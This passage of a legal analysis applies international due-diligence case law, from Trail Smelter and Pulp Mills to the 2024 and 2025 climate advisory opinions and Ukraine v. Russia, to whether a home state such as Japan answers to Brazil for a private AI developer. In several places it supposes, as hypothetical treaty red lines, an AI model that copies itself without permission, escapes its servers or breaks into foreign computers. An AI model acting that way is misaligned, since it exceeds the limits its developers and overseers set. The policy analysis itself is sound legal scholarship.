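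The tribunal also held that Canada was "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter". It added that, apart from the convention, the Canadian government had a duty to see that the company's conduct met Canada's international obligations. Read alone, these sentences seem to make a government responsible for any private polluter in its territory.

However, Canada had conceded most of this before the tribunal met. In the 1938 decision, the arbitrators noted that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. Canada also did not dispute the principle that a state must protect other states from harmful acts by private persons within its jurisdiction. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether the company's acts were attributable to Canada, or whether Canadian officials had been careless. It did not examine what those officials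 knew about the smelter, when they learned it or what powers they had.

The convention also limits the precedent because it required the tribunal to apply American law and practice on such questions as well as international law, and to seek a solution "just to all parties concerned". The tribunal therefore ordered the smelter not to cause any fume damage for which an American court would award compensation. This is closer to a guarantee of results than to due diligence, and it would be hard to impose on a state that had not agreed to that kind of settlement.

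Trail Smelter is therefore good authority for the principle that a state must not let private activity on its territory seriously injure another state. It is much weaker authority on how to treat a government that denies responsibility and declines to arbitrate, as Japan might well do.

### The duty to inform in Pulp Mills

In Pulp Mills, Uruguay did deny responsibility. The River Uruguay forms part of its border with Argentina, and in 1975 the two countries signed a treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, that set up a joint commission known by its Spanish initials, CARU. Either country could take a dispute about the treaty to the International Court of Justice. Argentina did so in May 2006, objecting to two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised near Fray Bentos. The Spanish company ENCE abandoned its project that September, but the other mill, Orion, opened on 9 November 2007. Its builder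 was Botnia, a pair of Uruguayan companies that a Finnish firm had formed for the purpose.

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice separated the procedural duties to inform, notify and negotiate from the substantive duty to prevent pollution. Breaching one kind of duty does not automatically mean breaching the other. If a treaty required states to investigate or report on AI developers, this distinction would support treating a failure to do so as a breach in its own right.

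Under the 1975 treaty, Uruguay had to tell CARU about a planned mill before authorising it. CARU asked for information about the ENCE project in October 2002 and again in April 2003. Uruguay sent a summary written for the general public, which CARU considered inadequate. CARU asked twice more, but Uruguay authorised the mill anyway. In February 2005, Uruguay authorised the Orion mill without first sending CARU any information about it.

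Uruguay argued that CARU already knew about both projects because the companies had told it. The Court replied that information from companies or other non-governmental sources could not replace information from the state, because the treaty placed the duty on the state. AI developers often publish safety reports about their own models. If a treaty required Japan to report on Japanese developers, Japan could not meet that duty by relying on the developers' reports.

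The Court also found that Argentina should have received the full environmental impact assessments, through CARU, before Uruguay decided whether the projects were acceptable. Argentina received the ENCE assessment 18 days after the authorisation, and the Orion file about six months or more after. Uruguay said its own legislation did not require it to send the assessments earlier, but the Court did not accept domestic law as an excuse. Uruguay had authorised construction while the two countries were still supposed to be negotiating. Once the talks failed, in February 2006, Uruguay was free to build at its own risk.

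Article 10 of the treaty gave Argentina the right, once notified of a project, to inspect the works and check whether they matched the submitted plan. The United States had no such right at Trail. A similar clause for AI would let a foreign inspector compare a training run with what the developer had declared. But Argentina and Uruguay agreed to Article 10 for one river, and the judgment does not make it a general right.

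### Vigilance over private operators

On pollution itself, the Court said Uruguay had to act with due diligence in respect of all activities under its jurisdiction and control, including those of companies it did not own. Uruguay therefore had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with a certain level of vigilance, and exercise administrative control over "public and private operators", for example by monitoring them. A government that passed a good law but never checked compliance would fail this test.

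The Court examined Uruguay's own conduct, so unlike the Trail tribunal, it did not need the state to accept responsibility for what the company had done. The duty came directly from Article 41 of the river treaty, but the Court also traced the customary principle of prevention to the due diligence that every state owes in its own territory.

The Court also held that general international law may now require a state to carry out an impact assessment when a planned industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. A state that authorised such an activity without an assessment would not have exercised due diligence. The assessment must come before the project begins, and once operations start, their effects must be monitored continuously, where necessary for the life of the project.

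For AI, the obvious counterpart would be to test a planned system for dangerous capabilities before training or release, and to keep testing it afterwards. But the Court was writing about industrial activity and the environment, and later rulings on due diligence affect how far the idea can be extended to AI.

The Court also left the content of an assessment largely to national law. A state must consider the project's size and nature and the harm it might do, but international law does not prescribe a standard list of contents. This weakened Argentina's complaint that nobody had properly considered other sites for the mill. The Court was not convinced, partly because a study for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank affiliate helping to finance Orion, showed that Botnia had evaluated four locations. A home state with the same freedom could choose easy safety tests and still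 say it had assessed the risk. An accuser would then have to show that the tests were too weak for the danger.

### Who had to prove what

Argentina tried to shift the burden of proof. It argued that the river treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the mill would not cause significant damage. It also argued that the treaty put an equal burden on both countries, so Uruguay had to prove the mill harmless and Argentina had to prove it harmful.

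The Court rejected both arguments. It kept the usual rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, whether applicant or respondent. A precautionary approach may help a court interpret a treaty, but it does not reverse the burden of proof. This makes it hard to argue that uncertainty about AI risk alone requires a home state to prove a model safe, and states would have to write that requirement into a treaty.

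The International Court of Justice added that its rule did not excuse a respondent from helping. Argentina had to present its evidence first, but Uruguay should co-operate by providing evidence "in its possession" that could help the Court resolve the dispute. An accusing state could cite this passage against a government that had a developer's test results and withheld them.

The passage covers only co-operation between parties to a case, so it does not require a state to answer a diplomatic note. It is also limited to evidence in the respondent's possession. If Japan had never asked the developer for its training records, it could truthfully tell a court that it had none. The duty of vigilance partly closes this gap, because a government that has collected nothing may have trouble showing that it monitored the company. The Court did not set a penalty for failing to co-operate, and what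 judges may infer from a refusal is a separate question.

Argentina also said that Uruguay had much greater, perhaps exclusive, access to the facts about the mill's discharges. The Court disagreed and saw no disadvantage to correct, because Argentina had produced a good deal of data itself and Uruguay's material was either already public or available to Argentina during the case.

### What the measurements showed

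The Court had plenty of data. An Argentine scientific team took measurements at ten sites, and Uruguay's environmental agency took them at sixteen. Botnia monitored four sites and tested the effluent, reporting to the agency and the International Finance Corporation. Uruguay's water utility sampled the intake for the town's drinking water.

Some sites were more useful than others. All of Argentina's were on its own side of the river, and only three were near the plant. Another three were in a bay and a lagoon, and Argentina's own scientists described the bay as relatively detached from the river. The Uruguayan agency had monitored the area since March 2006, but the Argentine team began work in November 2007, when the mill opened. According to Uruguay's lawyers, Argentina used Uruguay's figures for the condition of the water before the mill opened. Argentina did not contest this at the hearing.

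The judges gave most weight to the data and less to the rival experts' interpretations, much as the Trail tribunal had done. They also criticised both countries for presenting scientists as members of their legal teams, which prevented the other side from questioning them as witnesses. Two judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, dissented in part because they thought the Court should have sought independent expert help with such technical evidence. Their objection would apply at least as strongly to a dispute over the logs of a training run.

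On 9 January 2008, two months after the mill opened, its effluent contained 13 milligrams per litre of adsorbable organic halogens (AOX), a standard measure of chlorinated compounds from pulp mills. The limit was 6, but the mill's permit allowed averaging over a year. If the company had taken daily readings, the annual average could have included one day at 13 and still met the limit, as long as the other 364 days averaged no more than about 5.98. The Court had no convincing evidence that the reading was more than an isolated episode, so it did not find Uruguay in breach.

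An AI red line might not depend on averages. If a treaty forbade any model from copying itself without permission, one proven case would be enough to show a breach. If it required developers to keep some failure rate below a threshold, the accuser would need a series of results, and a leaked record of a single bad test would probably not be enough. By choosing between these rules, the drafters would in effect decide how much of the company's records an accuser has to obtain.

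The Court also found no breach over phosphorus, which feeds algae. About 19,000 tonnes entered the river each year, and the mill contributed about 15 tonnes in 2008, less than a tenth of one per cent. Neither CARU nor Argentina had a phosphorus standard, so the Court used Uruguay's. The mill's effluent averaged 0.59 milligrams per litre in 2008, well below the Uruguayan limit of 5. The river did exceed Uruguay's water-quality standard for phosphorus, but it had contained a lot of phosphorus before the mill opened, and Uruguay was taking steps to compensate for what the mill added.

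This reasoning matters for AI. If states agree on a vague limit and no international body quantifies it, a court may judge a developer by its home state's rules. And if the harm is diffuse, such as a general rise in automated hacking, a company can argue that its share is negligible. A red line on what a particular model can do would avoid that argument.

Argentina also failed to prove that the mill had caused an algal bloom on 4 February 2009. It pointed to satellite images and to effluent products in the algae. Uruguay suggested that the bloom had started far upstream, or that extra sewage from the crowds at a carnival in an Argentine town had fed it. The two countries agreed that heat, slow water and nutrients all encourage algae, but the Court was not satisfied that the mill's nutrients had caused this bloom.

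Argentina also claimed, based on Uruguay's data, that dissolved oxygen had fallen to 3.8 milligrams per litre, below the required minimum of 5.6. Uruguay answered that the figure measured the water's demand for oxygen, which should be low. The Court found nothing to support Argentina's reading, and Argentina's own measurements contradicted it. A foreign government that obtained a developer's internal test results could easily make a similar mistake, since the results may be hard to interpret without help from the people who designed the tests.

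Argentina also reported finding nonylphenols, compounds associated with some industrial detergents, and named the mill as the likely source. Uruguay filed affidavits in which company officials denied that the mill had ever used them. The Court found no clear evidence connecting the chemicals to the mill. A home state could file similar statements from an AI developer's staff. Argentina could at least test the water for the compound, but Brazil might have no evidence to counter a sworn denial.

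The Court declared that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to inform, notify and negotiate, but found no breach of its substantive duties on pollution. It treated the declaration as sufficient redress and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the Orion mill. The mill stayed open, and Uruguay had to continue monitoring it.

### No river to sample

In both cases, any harm had to cross a border physically, so the complaining state could measure it in its own territory without the company's permission. The United States measured the air at Northport, and Argentina sampled water from its own side of the river.

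A government can do something similar with an AI model once the developer releases it. Brazil could send the model questions through the company's public service, record the answers and repeat the tests. If the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, Brazil could run the model on its own machines. These tests would show what the released version does under the conditions Brazil tried, but not what an earlier version could do, what the company's own tests had found or whether managers had ignored a warning. If Brazil had access only through the company's service, the company could change or withdraw the model after the accusation became public.

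A private training run produces even less evidence. Nothing has to leave the data centre in Iceland, so Brazil may have nothing to measure.

The finding that Argentina was not at a disadvantage would therefore be hard to apply to such a case, because Argentina had its own measurements and could see Uruguay's, while Brazil might have neither. Brazil could fairly argue that the Court's reasoning supports giving it some help with proof. But the Court rejected Argentina's complaint on the facts, so it did not have to decide what help a disadvantaged accuser should get.

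Although Argentina borders the river, it depended on Uruguay for measurements of the mill's effluent. The AOX reading of 13 was in monitoring reports that Uruguay submitted, which came from its environmental agency and the lender's consultants. Argentina could use the reading because somebody in Uruguay had required the tests and kept the results. If Japan has never required a developer to test for self-copying, Brazil may have no equivalent report to request.

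## How strict the duty is and whether it covers AI

The lack of a test report would count against Japan only if Japan had a duty to require the test. That depends on how much effort due diligence requires and whether the duty covers AI. The fullest guidance on effort comes from three advisory opinions, in which judges answer a general legal question without deciding a dispute. These opinions do not bind states, but governments and later courts give them a lot of weight. All three are about the environment, so they are harder to apply to AI.

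### "Responsibility to ensure"

In 2010, Nauru was sponsoring a private company that hoped to mine the deep seabed, and it worried about what it would owe if the company caused damage. The International Seabed Authority, which oversees such mining, asked a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to explain a sponsor's duties. The chamber answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

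The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the convention's rules. The chamber explained that the convention binds only states, while contractors operate under national law. The rules therefore take effect for a contractor only because the sponsoring state must use its power over that contractor.

The chamber considered it unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a company under its jurisdiction, but also unsatisfactory to say only that private conduct is not the state's own. A duty to "ensure" is a compromise between the two, and the chamber classed it as an obligation of conduct.

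At a minimum, the sponsor must have laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. The chamber rejected strict liability (liability without fault), so a sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage the contractor causes. Even a careless sponsor is liable under the Convention only if someone proves that its failure caused damage. A similar AI treaty could leave Brazil without compensation if Japan had supervised the developer properly and the developer could not pay.

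The chamber also held that these general duties are the same for rich and poor sponsoring states. If they differed, companies from developed countries could set up subsidiaries in developing ones to get lighter regulation, and the chamber warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". AI companies could do much the same by moving their legal seat or renting a data centre abroad.

### Risk, science, standards and capacity

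The chamber called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that were good enough a few years ago may fall short once scientists learn more, and riskier activities call for more care. Looking for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit in detail, which is less risky than mining it. By the same logic, a home state would owe more vigilance over a frontier model that can run software by itself than over a small translation program.

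The International Court of Justice gave a longer list of criteria in its climate change opinion of 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The duty to prevent arises when there is a risk of significant harm. The Court assesses that risk by considering both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. It expects more from the state as either increases, so a small chance of a catastrophe can require serious precautions.

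The chance that a self-copying model will escape is hard to calculate because AI has no long accident record. The Court partly dealt with this kind of uncertainty by adopting a passage from the 2011 opinion, which says that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards risks of which there are "plausible indications", even when the scientific evidence is incomplete. Japan therefore could not wait for proof that self-copying models are dangerous. Brazil would still need some evidence of the danger, such as test results from similar models, because a purely theoretical worry might not be enough.

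States must also "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm. A government therefore could not defend itself against an accusation by saying that it had never asked the developer anything. The Court made an exception for states that lack the capacity to obtain such information or act on it properly. A poor country that hosts a data centre but has no AI specialists might rely on that exception, but the home state of a leading developer would find that much harder.

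Non-binding international standards can raise the level of diligence required of a state. The Court mentioned recommended technical practices and certain decisions by conferences of the parties to the climate treaties. This could be important for AI, where most of what states have agreed so far is voluntary. Brazil might argue that the Paris Call's commitment to third-party evaluation shows what a careful government does. But only a handful of states have signed the Paris Call, whereas nearly all take part in the climate conferences, so a home state that had not signed could reasonably object to being judged by it.

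A state's capacity affects almost every other factor in how strict its duty is. Each state must use "all the means at its disposal", so wealthy states with strong institutions must do more, and a state's duty grows with its capacity. Limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state altogether. The Court also expects states to use readily available technology to address a risk, although cost matters. If a cheap and reliable test for self-copying by AI systems existed, a rich home state would struggle to justify not requiring developers to run it.

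All of this presupposes a national system of rules and enforcement, which the Court required, as it had in *Pulp Mills*. If the duty covers AI, a home state whose officials have no legal power to examine a developer's most dangerous work could be in breach for that reason alone, whatever the officials did in a particular case.

### An objective test that includes private companies

ITLOS had given its own climate opinion on 21 May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024) states that the measures a state takes against marine pollution from greenhouse gases "should be determined objectively", in light of the best available science and relevant international rules. The standard is stringent because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high, and it can be even stricter for pollution that reaches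 other states. The law firm Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties* notes that the tribunal also acknowledged how hard it is to establish causation.

The International Court of Justice likewise held that courts should decide objectively whether there is a risk of significant harm and what due diligence requires in each case. A court would ask what a state with Japan's knowledge and resources ought to have done, so Japan could not win simply by showing that its ministers honestly thought their review was adequate. As in *Pulp Mills*, though, Japan would have some freedom to decide what its assessments cover.

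Both courts applied the duty to private business. Under the 2024 opinion, the state with jurisdiction must carry out an impact assessment for any planned activity, "either public or private", that may cause substantial marine pollution through greenhouse gases. States must also monitor the effects of activities they have permitted. But Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* notes that ITLOS did not think it reasonable to hold a state accountable for private actors' pollution if the state has supervised them with due diligence.

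Some governments told the International Court of Justice that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The Court replied that this question does not arise when a state is accused of failing to regulate those companies, because that failure is the state's own conduct. This supports the argument from neglect that Brazil would probably make against Japan.

It is less clear that a court would apply the strict standard from the climate opinions to AI. The International Court of Justice set a general standard for all states partly because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established", and it relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI experts disagree much more about the likelihood of the worst outcomes. Japan could argue that a court should judge its diligence case by case and not set a demanding general standard until the science is firmer.

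One passage of the United Nations text could help an accuser by shifting the burden of proof to the accused state. Under it, a state that stays outside a climate treaty and does not co-operate in an equivalent way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its customary obligations. If most states joined an AI treaty and a leading home state refused, other governments could cite this passage to argue that the home state must justify its own rules for developers. The argument would be weak today because there is no widely accepted AI treaty to compare those rules with.

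### Costa Rica's missing assessment

A state that claims to have made an assessment may also have to prove it. Costa Rica could not do so in a dispute with Nicaragua that the International Court of Justice decided on 16 December 2015. Costa Rica had built a road nearly 160 kilometres long, much of it beside the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. Nicaragua complained that the works were washing sediment into the river and that Costa Rica had not assessed their environmental impact beforehand.

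The Court said that before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a government must find out whether there is a risk of significant cross-border harm. If there is, it must carry out a full impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the government must notify and consult the other state in good faith where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

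At the hearings, Costa Rica's lawyers said that officials had made a preliminary assessment when they decided to build the road, and had concluded that it posed no significant risk. The Court accepted that a preliminary assessment is one way to carry out the first step, but Costa Rica had produced no evidence that it had made one. The judges assessed the risk themselves, considering factors including the length of the road, its closeness to the river and the protected wetlands in the area, and found that Costa Rica should have carried out a full assessment.

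Costa Rica later commissioned environmental studies, but they examined stretches of road it had already built. Costa Rica argued that a national emergency had exempted it from an assessment. The Court found no emergency that would have justified building without one, and held that Costa Rica had breached its duty.

Nicaragua did better in a related case decided in the same judgment. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had not properly assessed its plan to dredge the San Juan. Nicaragua had a 2006 study that was mainly about its own environment but also found that dredging would not significantly affect the flow of Costa Rica's Colorado River. Experts for both countries later confirmed this, and the Court found no risk that required a full assessment. The experts' agreement probably mattered at least as much as the study, but Nicaragua could show that somebody had considered the question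 before the work began.

If the same approach applies to AI, Japan should keep a dated record of its decisions about a developer, showing what officials knew about a planned training run, which dangers they considered, what tests they asked for and why they thought those tests were enough. An official's recollection years later would be much less convincing. Like Costa Rica's later studies, a safety report that the developer wrote after releasing the model could not show that anyone had checked the risk in time.

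This does not reverse the burden of proof, because it was Costa Rica that asserted it had made an assessment. The rule still helps an accuser, who could hardly prove from outside that a meeting in a foreign ministry never took place. The state can keep its record confidential until there is a dispute, so writing it need not reveal the developer's secrets.

### Arguments for extending the duty to AI

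The 2015 judgment applied the assessment rule to proposed activities generally, not just industrial ones, but the harm was still environmental. Applying the duty to AI requires a reason to extend it beyond the environment. International lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita Dias offered several reasons in a chapter they wrote in 2021, before either climate opinion.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, start from the premise that international obligations generally apply to whatever technology states use. They see due diligence as a standard of care within a "patchwork" of separate duties to protect others, rather than as a single free-standing duty. They argue that at least two general duties in that patchwork cover AI. The first is the duty, from *Corfu Channel*, not to knowingly let one's territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The second is the no-harm principle,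 which requires a state to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment in other states.

The *Corfu Channel* duty applies only if the state knew or should have known of the act. In Coco and Dias's example, companies in one state use facial recognition software on people in another, whose ethnic groups it was not trained to recognise. Coco and Dias argue that the companies' government should have known the software could fail, because this weakness is well documented. The no-harm principle can apply when there is only a risk of significant harm, so a government has to keep up with the science even without a warning about a particular system.

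Coco and Dias also argue that the no-harm principle was never purely environmental. They trace it to disputes about weapons, hostile propaganda and the treatment of foreigners, and quote an International Law Commission rapporteur who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to limit the subject to ecological questions. They point to state practice on non-physical losses, including anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. They also cite a 1936 convention that required states to keep broadcasts from their territory from inciting war.

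Some of these examples are weaker than others. Anxiety and relocation costs often follow from a physical danger such as a nuclear accident. The broadcasting convention could support the opposite view, since governments may have negotiated it because no general rule already covered broadcasts. Even so, the examples make it hard to argue that states have only ever taken responsibility for physical pollution such as smoke and dirty water.

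Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive a duty on states to regulate AI development from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and applies to any threat to human existence, even when scientists disagree about its probability. They concede that there is no scientific consensus on the danger from AI, but consider the risk above zero and the possible loss so large that governments must not wait for certainty. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

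This argument is weakest on the legal status of precaution. In 2011, the seabed chamber wrote only of a "trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that precaution, where it applies, guides states in meeting their duty to prevent environmental harm. Neither court described it as a general principle covering every technology. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so Brazil would need a further argument to invoke Japan's duties under those treaties on behalf of people in Brazil. And many red lines cover dangers well short of human extinction.

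More recent work shows why governments might want such a duty, though not that they have accepted one. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains. In one of her examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives false health information. The local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Tran is mostly concerned with compensation after harm. She doubts that risk assessments can reliably predict harms that emerge only when people use a system. If she is right, it would be harder to blame a home state for not foreseeing a particular accident, but the case for requiring states to keep monitoring after release would be stronger.

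The United Nations text gives supporters another precedent for extending the duty. Some governments argued that the duty to prevent environmental harm applied only to direct cross-border damage, like that from a smelter, and not to climate change. The Court disagreed and applied it to the global climate, so supporters can argue that the Court has already extended an old duty to a problem its first cases did not cover. But the Court relied on earlier decisions about the environment as a whole, and no similar line of decisions exists for software.

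### Arguments against extending it

Opponents can accept Coco and Dias's description of due diligence and still reject their conclusion. If due diligence is only a standard of care within other duties, Brazil has to identify a duty that Japan owes it and that covers AI. The seabed chamber found such a duty in the Convention, and the Court in *Pulp Mills* found one in the river treaty. If no treaty sets the AI red line, Brazil would have to rely on customary law, which requires general state practice that states accept as legally binding. There is little practice of governments answering to each other for how private companies train AI models.

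The kind of harm is another obstacle, because the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover only physical consequences. Coco and Dias acknowledge this but treat it as a practical limit on the Commission's project, not a limit on the customary rule. They may be right, but the climate opinions do not settle the point, because greenhouse gases have physical effects. As of August 2026, IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) listed a fourth request for an opinion, also on climate change, as pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights.

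The limit would exclude some AI harms and not others. A model that helped someone shut down a hospital's power supply would cause physical harm, and one that helped someone make a pathogen might too. Mass disinformation or stolen personal data would be harder to count as physical harm. A model that copied itself onto Brazilian computers and used up their processing power would fall somewhere in between.

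States disagree about whether the duty applies to cyber operations, the closest test of whether they accept it for digital harm. In 2015, a UN expert group recommended that states not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology, but it called this a voluntary norm. Governments have since published their views on whether international law already requires it.

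Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have all called due diligence in cyberspace an obligation as well as a principle. The Dutch government acknowledged in 2019 that not all countries agree. It considers a breach of the duty possible without physical damage if the consequences for the other state are serious enough. Japan also said in 2021 that states have a due diligence obligation regarding cyber operations, and pointed out that this obligation could help a victim that cannot prove which state was behind an attack. The African Union also recognised the obligation in a common position adopted in 2024.

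The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal acceptance needed for a general duty of due diligence. The United Kingdom said the same year that state practice was not yet sufficient to establish a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Israel had expressed similar doubts in 2020, and New Zealand called the question unsettled. The American position matters most for AI because the leading developers are in the United States.

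These statements are only indirect evidence about AI. Governments were mostly thinking of hackers who attack one country from another. A state that is reluctant to promise to police all its computer networks may still accept that it should supervise a few large, identifiable AI developers, which is much more practical. Still, if states cannot agree on a duty to stop a known cyberattack from their territory, it is hard to show that they have accepted a duty to prevent private companies from building risky models.

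Present law probably supports a duty in the easier cases, where a home state has good evidence that a developer's model could cause serious physical harm abroad. Even then, a court would have to accept an argument by analogy. For other kinds of harm, the basis in customary international law is much weaker.

Brazil could cite Japan's published view on cyber operations against Japan, at least if the alleged danger were a model that breaks into foreign computers. Such a statement is not automatically a binding promise, but Japan would find it awkward to deny a principle it had publicly endorsed. Brazil would have no similar American statement to cite against the United States.

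### A red line crossed without harm

Suppose a Japanese developer has built a model that can copy itself without permission, but the model has never left the company's servers. Japan could argue that it is not responsible to Brazil because nothing has happened there. Whether that defence works depends on when the customary duty begins and when a state breaches it.

The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that states must act where there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred. Assuming that this duty covers AI, Brazil would not have to wait for the model to escape. But it would have to show that the model posed a real risk of significant harm outside Japan, not just that the developer had built a model that states had agreed to ban. The ban would be evidence that states thought such models dangerous, but it would not prove that this one was.

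Authorities disagree about when a breach occurs. Coco and Dias argue that a state breaches the no-harm principle only once the harm has happened and the state has failed to compensate for it. A breach of the *Corfu Channel* duty requires at least that an act contrary to another state's rights has occurred. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court took a similar approach to the duty to prevent genocide. On this view, Brazil's complaint about a contained model would be premature.

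Later authority supports the opposite view. In its 2025 opinion, the Court said that a state commits a wrongful act if it fails to exercise due diligence in preventing significant environmental harm, and that responsibility does not require damage. ITLOS had said in 2011 that a state may be responsible under customary law without material damage, and described the seabed treaty's damage requirement as an exception. But the General Assembly had asked the Court about states that had already caused significant harm to the climate, so the Court did not have to apply its statement to a danger that never materialised.

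In the Costa Rica–Nicaragua judgment, the Court held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road's impact, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. For lack of that proof, the Court dismissed the separate claim that Costa Rica had breached its substantive duty to prevent harm. Judge Joan Donoghue wrote separately that a state's lack of diligence while planning a project can make it responsible even if no material damage follows. Brazil's best claim about a contained model would therefore be that Japan failed to assess the risk, because that claim would not depend on harm having occurred. Brazil would probably receive no compensation, because there would be no damage.

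Crossing some red lines would not trigger the customary duty, even on its broadest reading. If a treaty banned social scoring and a government let a company score only people in its own country, other states might face no cross-border risk. Negotiators might also set a technical limit well below the point of danger to leave a safety margin. A developer could then exceed the limit slightly without creating a significant risk for anyone. In both cases, the accusing state would need a treaty that makes crossing the line a breach in itself, and the home state would have to be a party to it.

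## When an accusation obliges the home state to investigate

A state that owes other states due diligence does not necessarily have to investigate every complaint they make. No court or tribunal appears to have decided when a complaint about an AI system would require an investigation. The closest guidance comes from disputes over sea mines, donations to armed groups, fishing boats and a warship. The duty came from a treaty in every dispute except the one over sea mines.

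### Mines in Albanian waters

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north from Corfu through a channel that the Royal Navy had earlier swept for mines. Off the Albanian coast, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. Another destroyer, *Volage*, struck a second mine while towing *Saumarez*. By Britain's count, 44 men died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 mines from their moorings in the channel.

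In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and relied on a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded. The International Court of Justice held that this evidence fell short of the certainty that such a grave charge required. Albania said it had known nothing about the mines.

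The Court said that when an act contrary to international law has occurred in a state's territory or waters, that state "may be called upon to give an explanation". The state cannot evade the request by replying only that it does not know what happened or who was responsible. It may also, "up to a certain point", have to give details of how it used its means of information and inquiry.

This duty is modest. The state has to describe its efforts, such as whom it questioned and which records it checked, but the passage does not require it to hand over the records. The Court did not define the "certain point", so a government could argue that military or trade secrets lie beyond it. The Court also assumed that an unlawful act had already occurred. Mines had clearly damaged two ships, but Brazil and Japan would probably disagree about whether the developer had done anything forbidden.

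The Court also noted that, after the explosions, Greece immediately appointed a commission of inquiry, while Albania neither did so nor held the "judicial investigation incumbent, in such a case, on the territorial sovereign". The word "incumbent" suggests that the Court thought Albania had a duty to investigate. But the Court used the missing investigation as one piece of evidence that Albania had known about the mines, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. *Corfu Channel* is therefore good authority against a government that claims to know nothing, but weaker authority for treating a failure to investigate as a wrong in itself.

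### What Ukraine sent and how Russia replied

Seventy-five years later, the same court did find a state in breach for failing to investigate private persons. *Application of the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing* (2024) is the International Court of Justice's judgment of 31 January 2024 in Ukraine's case against Russia. The 1999 treaty at issue makes it an offence to provide or collect funds intending or knowing that they will pay for terrorist acts. It does not cover financing by a state itself, but it obliges states to act against anyone who commits the offence, including their own officials. An AI treaty could work similarly, by defining what developers must not do and obliging governments to act against those who do it.

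Article 9's duty to investigate applies when a state receives information that someone who has committed the offence, or "is alleged to have committed" it, may be in its territory. The state must then take whatever measures its domestic law requires to investigate the facts in that information.

In 2014, Ukraine's foreign ministry began sending Russia's foreign ministry diplomatic notes about people in Russia who were allegedly raising money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The groups were linked to the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics. The Court concentrated on three notes, dated 12 August, 29 August and 3 November 2014. In them, Ukraine summarised the kinds of attack it blamed on the groups, named several suspects, and gave details of the accounts involved and the types of items bought with the money.

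Ukraine's other notes were about weapons and equipment. They did not trigger the duty to investigate, because the Court held that "funds" in the treaty means resources provided for their monetary value, not the means of carrying out an attack. An accuser could make the same mistake with an AI red line. If a treaty banned only models that copy themselves without permission, detailed evidence that a model breaks into bank accounts would not trigger any duty under it.

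Russia first replied on 14 October 2014. It told Ukraine to provide "factual data", without specifying what was missing. Its next reply came on 31 July 2015. Russia had investigated two of the suspects and concluded that neither had funded the groups. It had ordered a search for personal and account data related to one other allegation. It said that several people did not exist in Russia or could not be located. It said only that it was still working to identify the people in the note of 29 August.

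The two governments disagreed about how much information Article 9 requires. Russia argued that Ukraine had to provide evidence giving rise to a reasonable suspicion against a specific person. Ukraine argued that the duty arose as soon as a state received information about an alleged offence, even if it did not identify anyone. The Court called the threshold "relatively low". The accuser does not have to establish that anyone committed the offence, and the facts it provides may be general, because an investigation is meant to find out the rest. The information does not have to come from a government, as long as it is credible, but a state need not investigate "unsubstantiated allegations".

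Ukraine's notes met this threshold, so Russia owed Ukraine a "meaningful investigation", following the procedures it would ordinarily use for a serious crime. Russia also had to try to co-operate with Ukraine and promptly inform it of the results. The Court found that Russia had not met these obligations. Almost a year after the first note, Russia had apparently not identified several of the suspects, although an international evaluation found that it generally answered requests for legal assistance within one to two months. If Russia had trouble finding a suspect, it should have told Ukraine what further information it needed.

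This is the most useful precedent for an accusing state, for two reasons. The Court did not find that anyone had financed terrorism, so a state can breach a duty to investigate even if nobody has proved the underlying offence. And Ukraine proved the breach largely with its own letters and the answers it received. If Japan had accepted a similar duty for AI, Brazil could show, without obtaining any files from the developer, that Japan had ignored a serious accusation.

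### Why the same notes could not freeze an account

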